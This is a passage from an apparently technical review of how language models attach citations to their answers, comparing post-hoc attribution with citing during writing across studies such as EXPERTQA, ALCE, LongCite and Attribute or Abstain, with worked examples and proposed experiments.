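A model can have the evidence for a claim in its input and still fail to cite it. Of the 414 claims that Opus 5 did not fully support with its quotations, about three quarters had full support in text it had already read. A better retriever would have made little difference to those claims. The recovery test was a form of post-hoc attribution because it looked for evidence for finished sentences. But it searched only a few relevant sections, which is much easier than searching the web for evidence for a sentence written from memory.

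The 85.1% may be somewhat too high. The program checked only that the new passages appeared in the guidelines, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone decided whether they supported the claims. When a model has to search for support, it may accept a passage that a separate judge would reject. The researchers could have reduced this risk by running the recovered passages through the original support test.

The recovery test also cannot show that a model used the passages it failed to quote. Opus 5 could have remembered from training that aspirin treatment starts in the 12th week, even if the guideline gave the same advice. Researchers could check this with Abbas and colleagues' method, by changing the 12th week to the 16th throughout the guideline and seeing which week the model recommends. If it still recommended the 12th, the missing quotation would suggest that it had relied on memory.

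### Effects of the prompt and the test

The instructions caused some of the incomplete evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage" after each claim. The limit of two or three sentences per answer also encouraged the models to put several facts in each sentence. Opus 5 wrote about three sentences per answer, so it may have kept to the limit by writing long ones.

The researchers ran the test again, changing only the instruction to ask for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", without requiring it to be short. On average, the models' quotations became 27% longer and their support rates rose by 11.3 percentage points. The fully supported share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5, from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini. Coverage hardly changed for most models. Only GPT-4.1-mini's fully supported share fell, from 13.2% to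 8.3%, because the model cited fewer of its claims and copied fewer quotations correctly.

Models can therefore quote more completely when the instructions ask for it, but Opus 5 still left 46% of its claims without full support. Some of its improvement may be due to chance, because its original score of 37.1% was the lowest of three runs of the same test. The other two runs scored 43.4% and 43.2%. Compared with the three-run average of 41.2%, the new prompt added about 13 points instead of 17.

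The judge may have been slightly too strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on about 90%. They rated as fully supported all 30 claims that the judge had, but also four or five of the 30 that it had called partly supported. If it was equally strict with Opus 5, the model's corrected share of fully supported claims in the main test would be 45% to 47%. Using a different judge did not close the gap with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the support rate was 38.9% for Opus 5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.4. With Grok 4.3, the rates were 29.6% and 64.1%.

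In other ways, the test was easier than ordinary use. GPT-4o-mini wrote every question from a section of the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained an answer, and the retriever usually found it. In practice, clinicians also ask questions that no guideline answers, and a system that searches the web often retrieves weaker sources. Zhang and colleagues expect models to do worse when the evidence is missing.

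The results also depend on judging each claim from short quotations alone. The specialists in *EXPERTQA* had longer passages or whole web pages, where they could have found the 12th week a few lines below the dose. With the same access, Opus 5 would probably score closer to 85% than to 37%, so the 37% doesn't show that newer models give less complete evidence than GPT-4 did in 2023. But clinicians with time to read only the quotations still couldn't check most of what Opus 5 told them.

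## Why evidence searched for after writing is often incomplete

Zhang and colleagues searched only a few guideline sections for missing quotations. A post-hoc system usually has to search a huge collection for evidence to support sentences that were not based on any particular source.

### What can go wrong at each step

Each step of post-hoc attribution can leave a claim with incomplete evidence:

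1. **Writing from memory:** A claim may be false, or may include a detail that no text in the collection mentions.
2. **Splitting the answer:** Each sentence loses the text around it but may still contain several facts.
3. **Making the query:** If the sentence begins with "It" or "This", the query may not identify its subject.
4. **Ranking passages:** The passage with the evidence may rank below the cut-off, or may itself refer to its subject only as "it".
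5. **Choosing a passage:** A high rank means that the words or meaning are similar, but a similar passage may not support the claim.
6. **Attaching it:** The program attaches the chosen passage, even if it's a poor match.

### Claims that lose their context

One sentence in the *EXPERTQA* answer about illegally obtained evidence begins, "This statement has been reaffirmed in United States v. Havens". Malaviya and colleagues used post-hoc claims alone as search queries. If they had done the same with this sentence, the query would not have specified which statement was reaffirmed, and the search could easily have returned the wrong part of the right case. The *Havens* ruling contains both "reaffirm" and "statements", but the court reaffirms an assessment of competing interests, and the statements are a defendant's answers under cross-examination.

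Adding the missing context from the answer's previous sentence turns the claim into "*United States v. Havens* reaffirmed the Supreme Court's statement in *James v. Illinois* that illegally obtained evidence is inadmissible as substantive evidence of guilt." This is a much better query, but no search can find support for the claim, because *Havens* was decided before *James*.

Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone is called decontextualisation. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) sets two conditions for a valid rewrite. Readers must be able to interpret the new sentence without any preceding text, and it must be true under the same conditions as the original was in its context. The paper's example is "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", from a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the World Cup. The rewrite replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national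 football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

A program that only replaces pronouns would miss that second change. Choi and colleagues tested such a program, and on sentences that needed editing, its output matched one of the human rewrites only 13% of the time. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on their examples matched 32% of the time. People's rewrites matched one another only about 28% of the time, because a sentence usually has several good rewrites.

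About 60% of the 11,290 Wikipedia sentences in Choi and colleagues' training set needed editing to stand alone, and 31% were already clear. Annotators considered the other 9% impossible to fix with small edits, often because they relied too heavily on the sentences before them. The fact-checking pipeline in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) leaves such sentences unchanged, so any search that follows still uses an ambiguous query. Choi and colleagues also chose articles that required little background knowledge, after finding medical and mathematical ones harder. Many of the answers in *EXPERTQA* are technical, so they may contain more sentences that are hard to rewrite.

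Adding context to a claim also makes it harder to support, because the evidence then has to support the added details too. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a claim about Ann Jansson. Her name alone could refer to more than one person, and "the Swedish footballer" makes clear which one. Adding her date of birth would rule out every document that doesn't mention it. They recommend rewriting the claim to remove the ambiguity while still allowing as many documents as possible to support it.

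One experiment used facts from ChatGPT's answers to measure how often adding unnecessary details to a claim leaves it unsupported. In one example, "The album was released in 2018" was rewritten as a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". A model then wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but did not mention that the album was a compilation, so the article supported the original claim but not the rewritten one. Unnecessary details caused this problem for 9.6% of claims with a simple rewriting prompt and 1.7% with a more cautious one. The problem might be less common with real documents, since these articles were written to leave out the added detail.

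In a second test, Gunjal and Durrett took 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic judge compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. Rewriting the claims with the researchers' own method reduced the judge's errors from 31.1% of claims to 25.3%. True claims that seemed to fit several people fell the most, from 16.2% to 9.2%, but true claims for which the judge found no supporting page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%. The rewritten claims averaged 15 words, about twice the original length.

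If a claim is rewritten for search with too little context, the search returns passages about the wrong subject, but adding too much context can leave the right passage supporting only part of the claim. Even a good rewriter may therefore replace one kind of incomplete evidence with the other. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) accordingly asks for rewrites that stay as close as possible to the original sentence.

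### Several facts in one claim

A claim can be perfectly clear and still make a poor query because it contains several facts. Suppose a model writes, "The Elsby bridge opened in 1931, closed in the flood of 1978 and cannot carry lorries over 12 tonnes." The collection has four relevant passages:

- **Town history:** "The Elsby bridge opened in 1931."
- **Flood record:** "The flood of 1978 closed the Elsby bridge."
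- **Weight notice:** "Elsby bridge: no lorries over 12 tonnes."
- **Visitor guide:** "A flood once closed the Elsby bridge. It has since opened again but cannot carry lorries."

The first three passages together support the whole claim. The guide gives neither the years nor a weight. Suppose a simple retriever counts how many of the query's words appear in each passage, ignoring small words such as "the", "over" and "cannot". The table shows the counts for the whole claim and for a separate query about each fact. Each separate query names the bridge.

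| Passage | Whole claim (11 words) | Opening (4 words) | Closure (5 words) | Weight limit (6 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town history | 4 | **4** | 2 | 2 |
| Flood record | 5 | 2 | **5** | 2 |
| Weight notice | 5 | 2 | 2 | **5** |
| Visitor guide | **7** | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The guide ranks first for the whole claim because it touches on all three facts, although it fully supports none of them. When the program searches for each fact separately, the right passage ranks first each time. Taking the top four passages for the whole claim would also work here, but a real collection might contain dozens of visitor guides, which could take all four places. Real retrievers are more sophisticated and may give extra weight to rare terms such as "1931", but they can have the same problem.

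*Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a retriever called MonoT5, which gives better matches higher scores. An answer listed many tests that a research paper had used, each described in a different part of the paper. When the query covered only one of those tests, the score for the sentence describing it rose from −0.043 to −0.021.

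To see whether splitting helps in general, the researchers had GPT-4 divide answer sentences into smaller units. They gave it the question and the whole answer so that it could cut the sentences at conjunctions and replace unclear references. They also told it to leave out text that needed no source. They then searched for evidence with these units, with whole sentences, and with very small facts produced by an earlier method, FActScore.

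One set of answers came from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines, and the other from people answering questions about research papers. The table gives F1 scores for finding the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. The retrievers were scored on their single best sentence, while GPT-4 could return several, so the fairest comparison is across each row.

| Answers and method | Whole sentences | Larger units | Very small facts |
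|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines, BM25 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Search engines, MonoT5 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Search engines, GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Research papers, BM25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Research papers, MonoT5 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Research papers, GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Splitting hardly helped the retrievers. Their small gains on the search engines' answers came from higher precision, which Ramu and colleagues attribute to leaving out sentences that needed no source, and not from finding more of the evidence. GPT-4 benefited more, especially on the research papers, where the share of marked evidence it found rose from 15% to 32%.

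These data were a weak test of compound claims, however. The search engines' sentences averaged one piece of marked evidence each, and answers about the papers averaged about 15 words. A score for the single best sentence also gives a search no extra credit for finding three sources for three facts. *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (2024) reports that ordinary retrieval did well at finding one best match, but a system that split the answer did better when several matches counted.

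Very small facts made poor search queries, partly because they had lost their context again. For example, one fact taken from an answer about painting cast iron was "The article provides a step-by-step guide", which identifies neither the article nor the guide's subject.

Some answers combine facts in a way that splitting at conjunctions cannot undo. *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer, "Yes, both were American," names neither man, and the evidence for it is in two documents. To find that evidence, a system has to work out that the answer rests on two facts, Derrickson's nationality and Wood's. Balasubramaniam and colleagues therefore argue that post-hoc attribution is often a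 reasoning problem rather than a retrieval problem.

GPT-4.1-mini searched for evidence for finished answers, with and without first breaking each answer into facts. In both cases, it had the documents in its context and reasoned step by step. Breaking up the answers raised F1 from 0.696 to 0.802 on MuSiQue and from 0.608 to 0.751 on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require facts from several documents. F1 rose from 0.272 to 0.402 on the search engines' answers but fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.478, on the research papers.

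Other models left out much more evidence even when told to break up the answer. On MuSiQue, 97.9% of the sentences GPT-4o cited were right, but it cited only 23.6% of the sentences it needed. Most of its mistakes were therefore omissions, as in Buchmann and Gurevych's tests of citing during writing.

To reduce such omissions, Balasubramaniam and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 90,000 examples. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then received rewards for accurate citations. In simplified form, the accuracy reward was

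correct citations / ((1 − α) × citations given + α × citations needed).

With α = 0.5, this is the ordinary F1 score. They used 0.75, which penalizes missing evidence more heavily. Suppose an answer needs two citations. Giving only one scores 0.67 with α = 0.5 but 0.57 with α = 0.75. Giving both and adding a wrong one scores 0.80 with α = 0.5 and 0.89 with α = 0.75.

The trained model found 62.1% of the needed evidence across four datasets, compared with 55.4% for a version trained with α = 0.5, but its precision was lower (66.9% compared with 70.7%). Its F1 was 0.642, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.407 for the original model, even though the original used a slower method with a separate request for each fact.

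In both studies, the system already had the documents containing the evidence. A post-hoc system that searches the web has to find them first, so it must break up the answer without seeing them. It could split the sentence about the bridge, but without the question it could not tell who "both" refers to in "Yes, both were American."

### Missed evidence and claims without evidence

A better query can help only if the collection contains evidence for the claim. Ramu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often a search misses evidence that exists. Annotators had already marked the sentences that supported the search engines' answers, and each search covered about 130 sentences on average. With whole-sentence queries, MonoT5 found 54% of the marked evidence with its best match and 76% with its best four. Even with four matches, it missed about a quarter of the evidence in a small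 collection with a known source. The miss rate on the web could be higher or lower, because the web is far larger but repeats common facts on many pages.

Other claims have no supporting evidence in the collection. There are at least three kinds:

- **Wrong claims.** If the model writes that the Elsby bridge opened in 1932, the closest match may be the town history, which gives 1931.
- **Overly specific claims.** The model may add that the bridge opened on a rainy Tuesday. That could be true, but the town history might not mention the weather.
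- **Blended claims.** The model may write that floods led many towns in the region to replace their wooden bridge decks with steel. This could be a fair summary of many local histories, although none of them states it. Splitting the sentence would not help, because it makes a single general claim.

Malaviya and colleagues found that experts' questions often produced niche claims that web pages did not fully support, but did not count these claims. Researchers could estimate their number by sampling post-hoc claims with incomplete evidence and giving specialists plenty of time to look for better sources in the same collection. The search would be the main problem if the specialists usually succeeded, but if they rarely did, a better search would make little difference and the system would need to change the claims or leave them uncited.

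### When a system must attach something

If a system has to attach its best match to a claim, then whether it missed better evidence or none existed, it cites a related passage that doesn't fully support the claim, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

In *Think Before You Attribute*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek to summarise a research paper, then used their own system to match each sentence of the summaries with the most similar text in the paper. More than half of the matches were right for Perplexity and DeepSeek, but those for ChatGPT seemed almost random. The researchers at first took this for a fault in their system. When they searched the paper by hand, they found that ChatGPT had invented part of its summary. The system had matched the invented sentences with text in the paper anyway, because it had no way to report that a sentence had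 no source.

Ramu and colleagues give a smaller example from an answer about painting cast iron. One sentence says the paint is available on Amazon, but nothing in the source document supports this. MonoT5 matched the sentence to "Read on for our complete guide to painting cast iron easily at home." GPT-4 could return an empty list, and correctly did so.

The search engines' answers contained 573 sentences that needed no source. Splitting was supposed to filter out these sentences, but Ramu and colleagues' method still searched for evidence for 473 of them (83%).

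Batista and colleagues tried to avoid unnecessary citations by predicting whether each sentence needed no reference, one, or several. Their classifier used 24 features of the sentence, such as its length and the number of names in it. It was right for 95.7% of the sentences in a hand-cleaned dataset, where always predicting one reference would have been right for 84%. On two uncleaned datasets, it was right for 70.6% and 63.9%.

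But the classifier does not use the sources. It can identify sentences that seem too simple to need a citation, but it will probably classify an invented sentence full of names and dates as needing one. When the researchers used it on the summaries, it rarely marked a sentence as not needing a citation.

### A threshold for "no source found"

A system can also set a minimum score and leave a claim uncited if no passage reaches it. This reduces citations to incomplete evidence, but some claims with good evidence will also lose their citations.

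Suppose a system that searches for evidence after writing cites sources for 100 claims that need citations, and those sources fully support 60 of the claims. A threshold removes the citations from 25 of the 40 claims with incomplete evidence, but also from 6 of the 60 with full support.

| | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported claims | 60 | 54 |
| Claims with incomplete evidence | 40 | 15 |
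| Claims with no citation | 0 | 31 |
| Coverage, c | 100% | 69% |
| Support rate, s | 60% | 78% |
| Fully supported share, v | 60% | 54% |

The system now has a support rate of 54/69, or 78%, but its fully supported share has fallen. A threshold that only removes citations can never raise that share, but it can make a post-hoc system look more like a retrieve-and-read system, with more missing citations and a higher support rate, even though the answer and the search are the same.

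The threshold is worthwhile if a misleading citation does more than 1.24 times as much harm as a missing one. If each claim with incomplete evidence does h times as much harm as an uncited claim, the threshold changes total harm from 40h to 15h + 31, which is a reduction when h is greater than 31/25.

The right threshold is also hard to find. Ramu and colleagues note that it varies between datasets, and the Elsby example shows why a similarity score can mislead. When the whole claim is the query, the guide contains 64% of the query's words, while each of the three passages with the evidence contains at most 45%, so a threshold of 50% would keep the guide and reject the three passages. After the claim is split, the right passages contain at least 83% of the words in their queries and the guide contains at most 80%, so only a threshold between those two figures would separate them.

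An entailment judge is a more direct filter because it checks for support rather than similarity, but it has to be accurate. TRUE rejected about three quarters of the post-hoc claims that experts in *EXPERTQA* had called fully supported. If the experts were right, filtering with TRUE would have removed most of the good citations.

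## Experiments that compare citing during writing with citing afterwards

In *EXPERTQA*, the post-hoc answers differed from the retrieve-and-read answers in their wording, search queries and the passages they could cite. Other researchers have compared the two orders while keeping more of these factors the same.

The post-hoc systems in *EXPERTQA* differed from the retrieve-and-read systems both in when they retrieved evidence and in when they added citations. Some of the experiments below changed only one of these.

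### Answers written with and without sources

In 2022, Bohnet and colleagues compared the two orders on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Each system returned an answer of a few words and one Wikipedia paragraph. For 1,000 questions, a majority vote of five raters decided whether the paragraph supported the answer. A program also checked whether the answer exactly matched a reference answer.

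| System | Answers with support | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-and-read | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| Retrieve-and-read with reranking | 71.4% | 53.3% |
| Post-hoc | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Post-hoc with reranking | 59.0% | 49.5% |

With reranking, an entailment judge picked the best supporting passage from the 50 that the search returned. This added 5.9 points for retrieve-and-read and 3.4 for post-hoc attribution. It also changed the retrieve-and-read answers, but not the post-hoc answers. Even without the judge, a post-hoc system's support score was 55.6% when it considered 50 passages and cited the highest-ranked one that contained the answer, compared with 49.4% when it always cited the top passage.

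The post-hoc query included the question as well as the answer, so missing context cannot fully explain why these systems gave weaker evidence. The two systems also used different models. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, wrote the post-hoc answers from memory after seeing 64 examples. The retrieve-and-read system used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the full set of training questions.

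The main results seem to show a trade-off, in which searching first gives better support and searching afterwards gives more exact answers. Another version of the retrieve-and-read system did better on both, scoring 63.3% for support and 53.3% for exact answers. Its model read all 50 passages and wrote an answer, and a program then cited the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. This version chose its citation after writing, by almost the same rule as the post-hoc system, but its support score was 7.7 points higher. The timing of the citation cannot explain that gap. Reading the passages before writing might, although the models, their training and the search queries also differed.

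Gao and colleagues compared citing during and after writing with one model, ChatGPT, on longer answers. In one setup, ChatGPT had five passages in its context and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it wrote from memory, and a program then cited the best match for each sentence among 100 passages. The program had found those passages by searching with the question, so here too the search did not depend on the sentence alone.

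The experiments used 1,000 questions from each of three sets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions that call for lists, and ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. In the table, recall on QAMPARI counts list items instead of sentences. Correctness is the share of expected content that the answer includes, though the exact measure differs between sets.

| Questions | Recall, cited during writing | Recall, cited afterwards | Correctness, cited during writing | Correctness, cited afterwards |
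|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 73.6 | 26.7 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| QAMPARI | 20.5 | 10.0 | 20.8 | 32.9 |
| ELI5 | 51.1 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 18.6 |

Gao and colleagues read some of the answers and concluded that when the model had sources, irrelevant passages often distracted it. When it wrote from memory, its sentences were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, so the program had trouble finding a match.

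The post-hoc program was also at a disadvantage because it attached only one passage to each sentence, while ChatGPT could cite up to three. The entailment judge, TRUE, may have widened the gap, since it rejected most of the post-hoc claims that experts in *EXPERTQA* had accepted. But Gao and colleagues' passages were short enough for TRUE to process in full, which removes one likely cause of its errors.

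Post-hoc attribution's lower recall on QAMPARI also does not account for answer length. ChatGPT listed an average of 17 items per answer when writing from memory and 5 when given passages. Multiplying these averages by recall gives about 1.7 supported items per answer for post-hoc attribution and 1.0 for citing during writing. Post-hoc attribution therefore produced more supported items, though a reader who wants a high proportion of supported items would prefer the shorter lists.

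Gao and colleagues also trained a small model to write answers from five passages without citing them, then used the same post-hoc program to add citations. Recall was 58.1 on ASQA and 39.3 on ELI5. On both sets, that is about two thirds of the way from ChatGPT's score for citing afterwards to its score for citing during writing. The small model's answers were much less correct than ChatGPT's, and Gao and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Still, the program had seemed very poor at finding evidence, and it did far better when the model had read some sources before writing.

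Searching between sentences did not help. In this setup, ChatGPT wrote its own queries while answering and received one passage at a time. Its citation recall on ASQA was 58.3, and its correctness fell to 32.4. Gao and colleagues found that it had trouble writing detailed queries before it had received any passages.

### Reading the same document in both cases

If the source is a single document that fits in the context, the model can read it before answering, whether citations are added during writing or afterwards. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) compared the two approaches this way in *Attribute or Abstain*, using five models and six tasks. The documents included research papers, contracts and government reports. In one setup, the model answered and cited paragraphs or sentences in a single step. In the other, it only answered, and a retriever then searched the document using both the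 task and the answer.

This removes most of the retrieval problem, since the evidence is always somewhere in the document. But it does not isolate the effect of citation timing, because the model chose the evidence in one setup and a retriever chose it in the other.

On average, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Flan-T5 gave better evidence when they cited while writing the answer than when a retriever found the evidence afterwards. GPT-4 scored 60.3 when citing while writing and 47.2 with the retriever. Two small models, Longchat and Mistral, did much better with the retriever, which raised Longchat's score from 10.5 to 40.5. Buchmann and colleagues attribute this to the small models' trouble following instructions, which also caused many missing citations in the tests of citation format.

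The averages combine two kinds of task. In three of the tasks, the model wrote an answer or a summary, and an automatic judge decided whether the evidence supported it. In the other three, the model gave a label, such as whether a contract contained a certain obligation, and a program compared the evidence with passages that people had marked. Averaging each kind separately gives a different picture:

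| Model | Written answers, cited in one step | Written answers, cited afterwards | Labels, cited in one step | Labels, cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4 | 62.3 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 41.7 |
| Longchat | 5.7 | 52.3 | 15.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral | 18.0 | 57.3 | 34.7 | 35.0 |

For written answers, citing afterwards did better with every model except GPT-4. With GPT-4, citing during writing led by less than 5 points, which could easily be due to chance because the researchers tested that model on only 100 examples per task. The overall advantage of citing during writing came mainly from the labels.

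The way the labels were scored put the retriever at a disadvantage. It returned a fixed number of passages, usually two, while people had often marked only one. In those cases, even if it found the right passage, half its citations were wrong and its F1 score could be no higher than 67. A one-word label also gave the retriever very little information to search with.

The retriever worked especially well on government reports. Flan-T5's summaries scored 90 with evidence retrieved afterwards and 71 with the model's own citations. Buchmann and colleagues explain that a summary repeats much of the document's wording, which makes it easy to match to evidence.

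In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of when a model cites, because the same model chose the evidence in both cases. They gave GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, 1,000 questions about long texts. It either cited as it wrote or answered first and added citations in a second pass, without changing the answer. GPT-4o judged the citations. The table shows citation F1 scores for four versions of each method.

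| Text available for citing | Cited during writing | Cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text, cited by sentence | 65.4 | 57.3 |
| Whole text, cited in 128-token chunks | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| Retrieved sentences | 79.1 | 62.8 |
| Retrieved chunks | 72.5 | 63.8 |

When GLM-4 could cite any sentence in the text, citing during writing scored 8.1 points higher overall than citing afterwards and did better on all five groups of questions. Part of the lead may come from its longer citations, which averaged 169 tokens compared with 147 and were therefore more likely to contain the needed support.

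GLM-4's answers were about 95% as correct when it cited during writing as when it did not have to cite. Having to cite may have led it to write sentences that were easier to support and to leave out harder points. The researchers could have checked this by removing the citations from the answers it wrote while citing and asking it to add citations afterwards.

The answers in the right-hand column are identical because GLM-4 wrote them once and each method only added citations afterwards. Since the answer and the moment of citing stay fixed, the column shows how much the score depends on the text GLM-4 chose from. GLM-4 scored 16.5 points higher when it chose from retrieved chunks rather than every chunk in the text, and 5.5 points higher when it did the same with single sentences. Narrowing the search beforehand could therefore matter more than whether the model cites during or after writing.

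Citing from retrieved text during writing gave the highest citation scores but worse answers. The models read only the retrieved text, so they had little to say that their sources didn't support. When GLM-4 summarized government reports from retrieved sentences, its citation score was 91.1, but its correctness score was only 29.0, compared with 65.9 when it had read the full reports. In Buchmann and colleagues' test, GPT-4's answers about research papers also had the best support, 83, when it read only two retrieved paragraphs. But they matched the reference answers less closely, scoring 56 compared with 68 when it read and cited the whole paper.

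### What "coverage" counts

Saxena and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested four kinds of method for citing during writing and four for citing afterwards on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all but one method. Their best-known figures compare the most advanced method from each group. On questions from ALCE, Gao and colleagues' benchmark, coverage was 75% when the system cited afterwards and 37% when it cited during writing. On FEVER, a set of short factual claims to verify, coverage was 74% afterwards and 27% during writing, but citation correctness was higher during writing, at 94% compared with about 75% afterwards.

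These figures seem to match the pattern in *EXPERTQA*, where the post-hoc systems cited more claims but supported them less well. However, Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the share of reference citations, the ones the data set lists as correct, that appear in the response. A system could cite every claim and still have low coverage if it cited good sources that were not on the list.

Even with that definition, the FEVER figures are inconsistent. The citation correctness score of 0.937 is the F1 score of perfect precision and a recall of 0.881. The paper defines recall as the share of reference citations that the system found, which is almost the same as its definition of coverage, yet recall is 88% and coverage is 27%. Both figures can be right only if they have different denominators, and the paper gives only one.

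The mismatch is reversed on REASONS, a set of sentences from scientific papers. When the model cited during writing without retrieval, recall was 2% and coverage was 95%. Both mismatches would make sense if coverage were the share of items with any citation and recall counted only those items. The 27% on FEVER would then mean that the model left most claims uncited. This is only a guess, and a caption in the paper refers to "entailed coverage", which suggests that coverage may also depend on whether the cited source supports the claim. The coverage figures therefore cannot show whether citing during or after writing leaves more claims uncited.

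The advanced methods also differed in more than timing. The one that cited during writing reasoned step by step, while the one that cited afterwards searched repeatedly and checked its citations. The simpler retrieval methods are a closer match, because both retrieved text before prompting the model:

| Data | Coverage, during writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, during writing | Correctness, afterwards |
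|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34.0% | 62.0% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 57.7% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| REASONS | 80.2% | 81.4% | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| FEVER | 70.2% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 67.1% |

On FEVER, the difference in coverage falls from 47 points to 5. FEVER and REASONS are also the sets where the wording varied least. The post-hoc methods received a finished sentence to cite, and the other methods had to reproduce or rewrite it with a citation. On these two sets, the timing of citation made little difference to coverage, whatever coverage measured. Correctness was 1 and 10 points higher for citing during writing. The large differences in coverage were on ALCE and LongBench-Cite, where the model wrote its own answers.

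Saxena and colleagues also had two university library staff assess 100 examples for each method and data set. They found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. These averages combine all the methods, including one labelled post-hoc even though its prompt asked for the answer and the citations in a single response. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing for strict claim verification. Their results show more clearly that retrieval matters than that either time of citing is better.

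### Why the results point in different directions

Post-hoc attribution did worst when the model had written from memory and the program had to search a large collection. Gao and colleagues' test on ASQA met both conditions, and recall was 47 points lower with post-hoc attribution than with citing during writing. Yeginbergen and colleagues got the opposite result in a 2026 experiment with ASQA questions. Gemma-3-12B scored 18 out of 100 for finding the right documents when it cited as it wrote. The score was 94 when a program searched for evidence for Gemma's finished answers.

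The number of documents probably explains much of this reversal. Gao and colleagues' program chose from 100 passages, whereas Yeginbergen and colleagues supplied an average of only 1.6 documents per question, after removing those without clear evidence. With so few documents, a program that cites one for every sentence will rarely miss the right one. Yeginbergen and colleagues' score also measured only whether the system cited the right document, not whether the document supported the sentence.

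On biomedical questions, which came with five documents each, the difference was much smaller. The post-hoc program scored higher than Gemma, which cited while writing, at finding the right document (47 against 37) but lower at finding the exact passage (17 against 29). Which method does better therefore depends on whether a study scores documents or passages.

The comparison also depends on how reliably the model cites its sources. If a model often fails to write citations in the required format, a program that adds them afterwards will look good even when its search is mediocre, as happened with Longchat. With a more reliable model, the program has fewer missing citations to fix, so its poor matches matter more. Results from 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate the advantage of citing afterwards for current models, most of which leave few claims uncited.

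### The missing clean test

None of these experiments kept the answers and passages the same and changed only when the citations were added. The method in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) comes close in one respect.

In that 2024 paper, a model first writes an answer with citations, and a fine-tuned model then corrects the citations without changing the text. But any improvement could come from the fine-tuning and not from citing later.

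*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a test of re-citing finished drafts on 63 research tasks. Re-citing raised a faithfulness score from 0.437 to 0.672 and precision from 0.698 to 0.765, but lowered recall from 0.385 to 0.275. The repairs could also drop weak claims, so the text changed too, and some of the gain may come from making fewer claims.

A clean test is possible because a program can make a language model continue from any text, including text it did not choose. It could work as follows:

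1. A model writes answers from numbered passages, without citations.
2. To test citing during writing, the program feeds each answer back to the model one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the model can add citations or move on. The program then supplies the next sentence of the original answer, whatever the model chose.
3. To test citing afterwards, the same model gets the same passages and the whole answer, and adds citations to each sentence or leaves it uncited.
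4. People who don't know which method produced the citations judge the evidence for each claim.

In the Elsby example, the model would be given the same sentence about the 12-tonne limit and the council's notice in both conditions. If it cited the notice only when it had the finished answer in its context, the timing of citing would have caused the missing citation. Similarly, a difference in support rate between the conditions would show that timing caused incomplete evidence.

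The difference between the two methods might be small, because a model that cites during writing also tends to add each citation after the sentence, and sometimes chooses it by matching words, as *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* found.

A model may also write different sentences when told to cite them, and holding the text fixed removes this effect. To measure it, the researchers could take answers that the model originally wrote with citations, remove the citations, and repeat the test. If those answers were easier to support under both methods, the instruction to cite had changed the writing.

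Two more comparisons would separate the other differences between retrieve-and-read and post-hoc attribution. Let v(text, query, moment) be the fully supported share. The text comes from sources or memory, the query is the question or the claim, and the moment of citing is during or after writing. The whole gap is then the sum of three parts:

- **Moment of citing:** v(sources, question, during) − v(sources, question, after)
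- **Search query:** v(sources, question, after) − v(sources, claim, after)
- **Writing from sources:** v(sources, claim, after) − v(memory, claim, after)

Gao and colleagues' results on ASQA allow a very rough version of this calculation. The total gap is 73.6 − 26.7 = 46.9 points. If their small trained model can stand in for ChatGPT, writing from sources accounts for 58.1 − 26.7 = 31.4 points. The other 15.5 points reflect the combined effect of when citations are added, which passages are chosen, and the limit of one citation per sentence. The small model is a poor substitute for ChatGPT, so the true split could be quite different. The split may also depend on the order in which researchers change the three conditions, so a full test would include all eight combinations.

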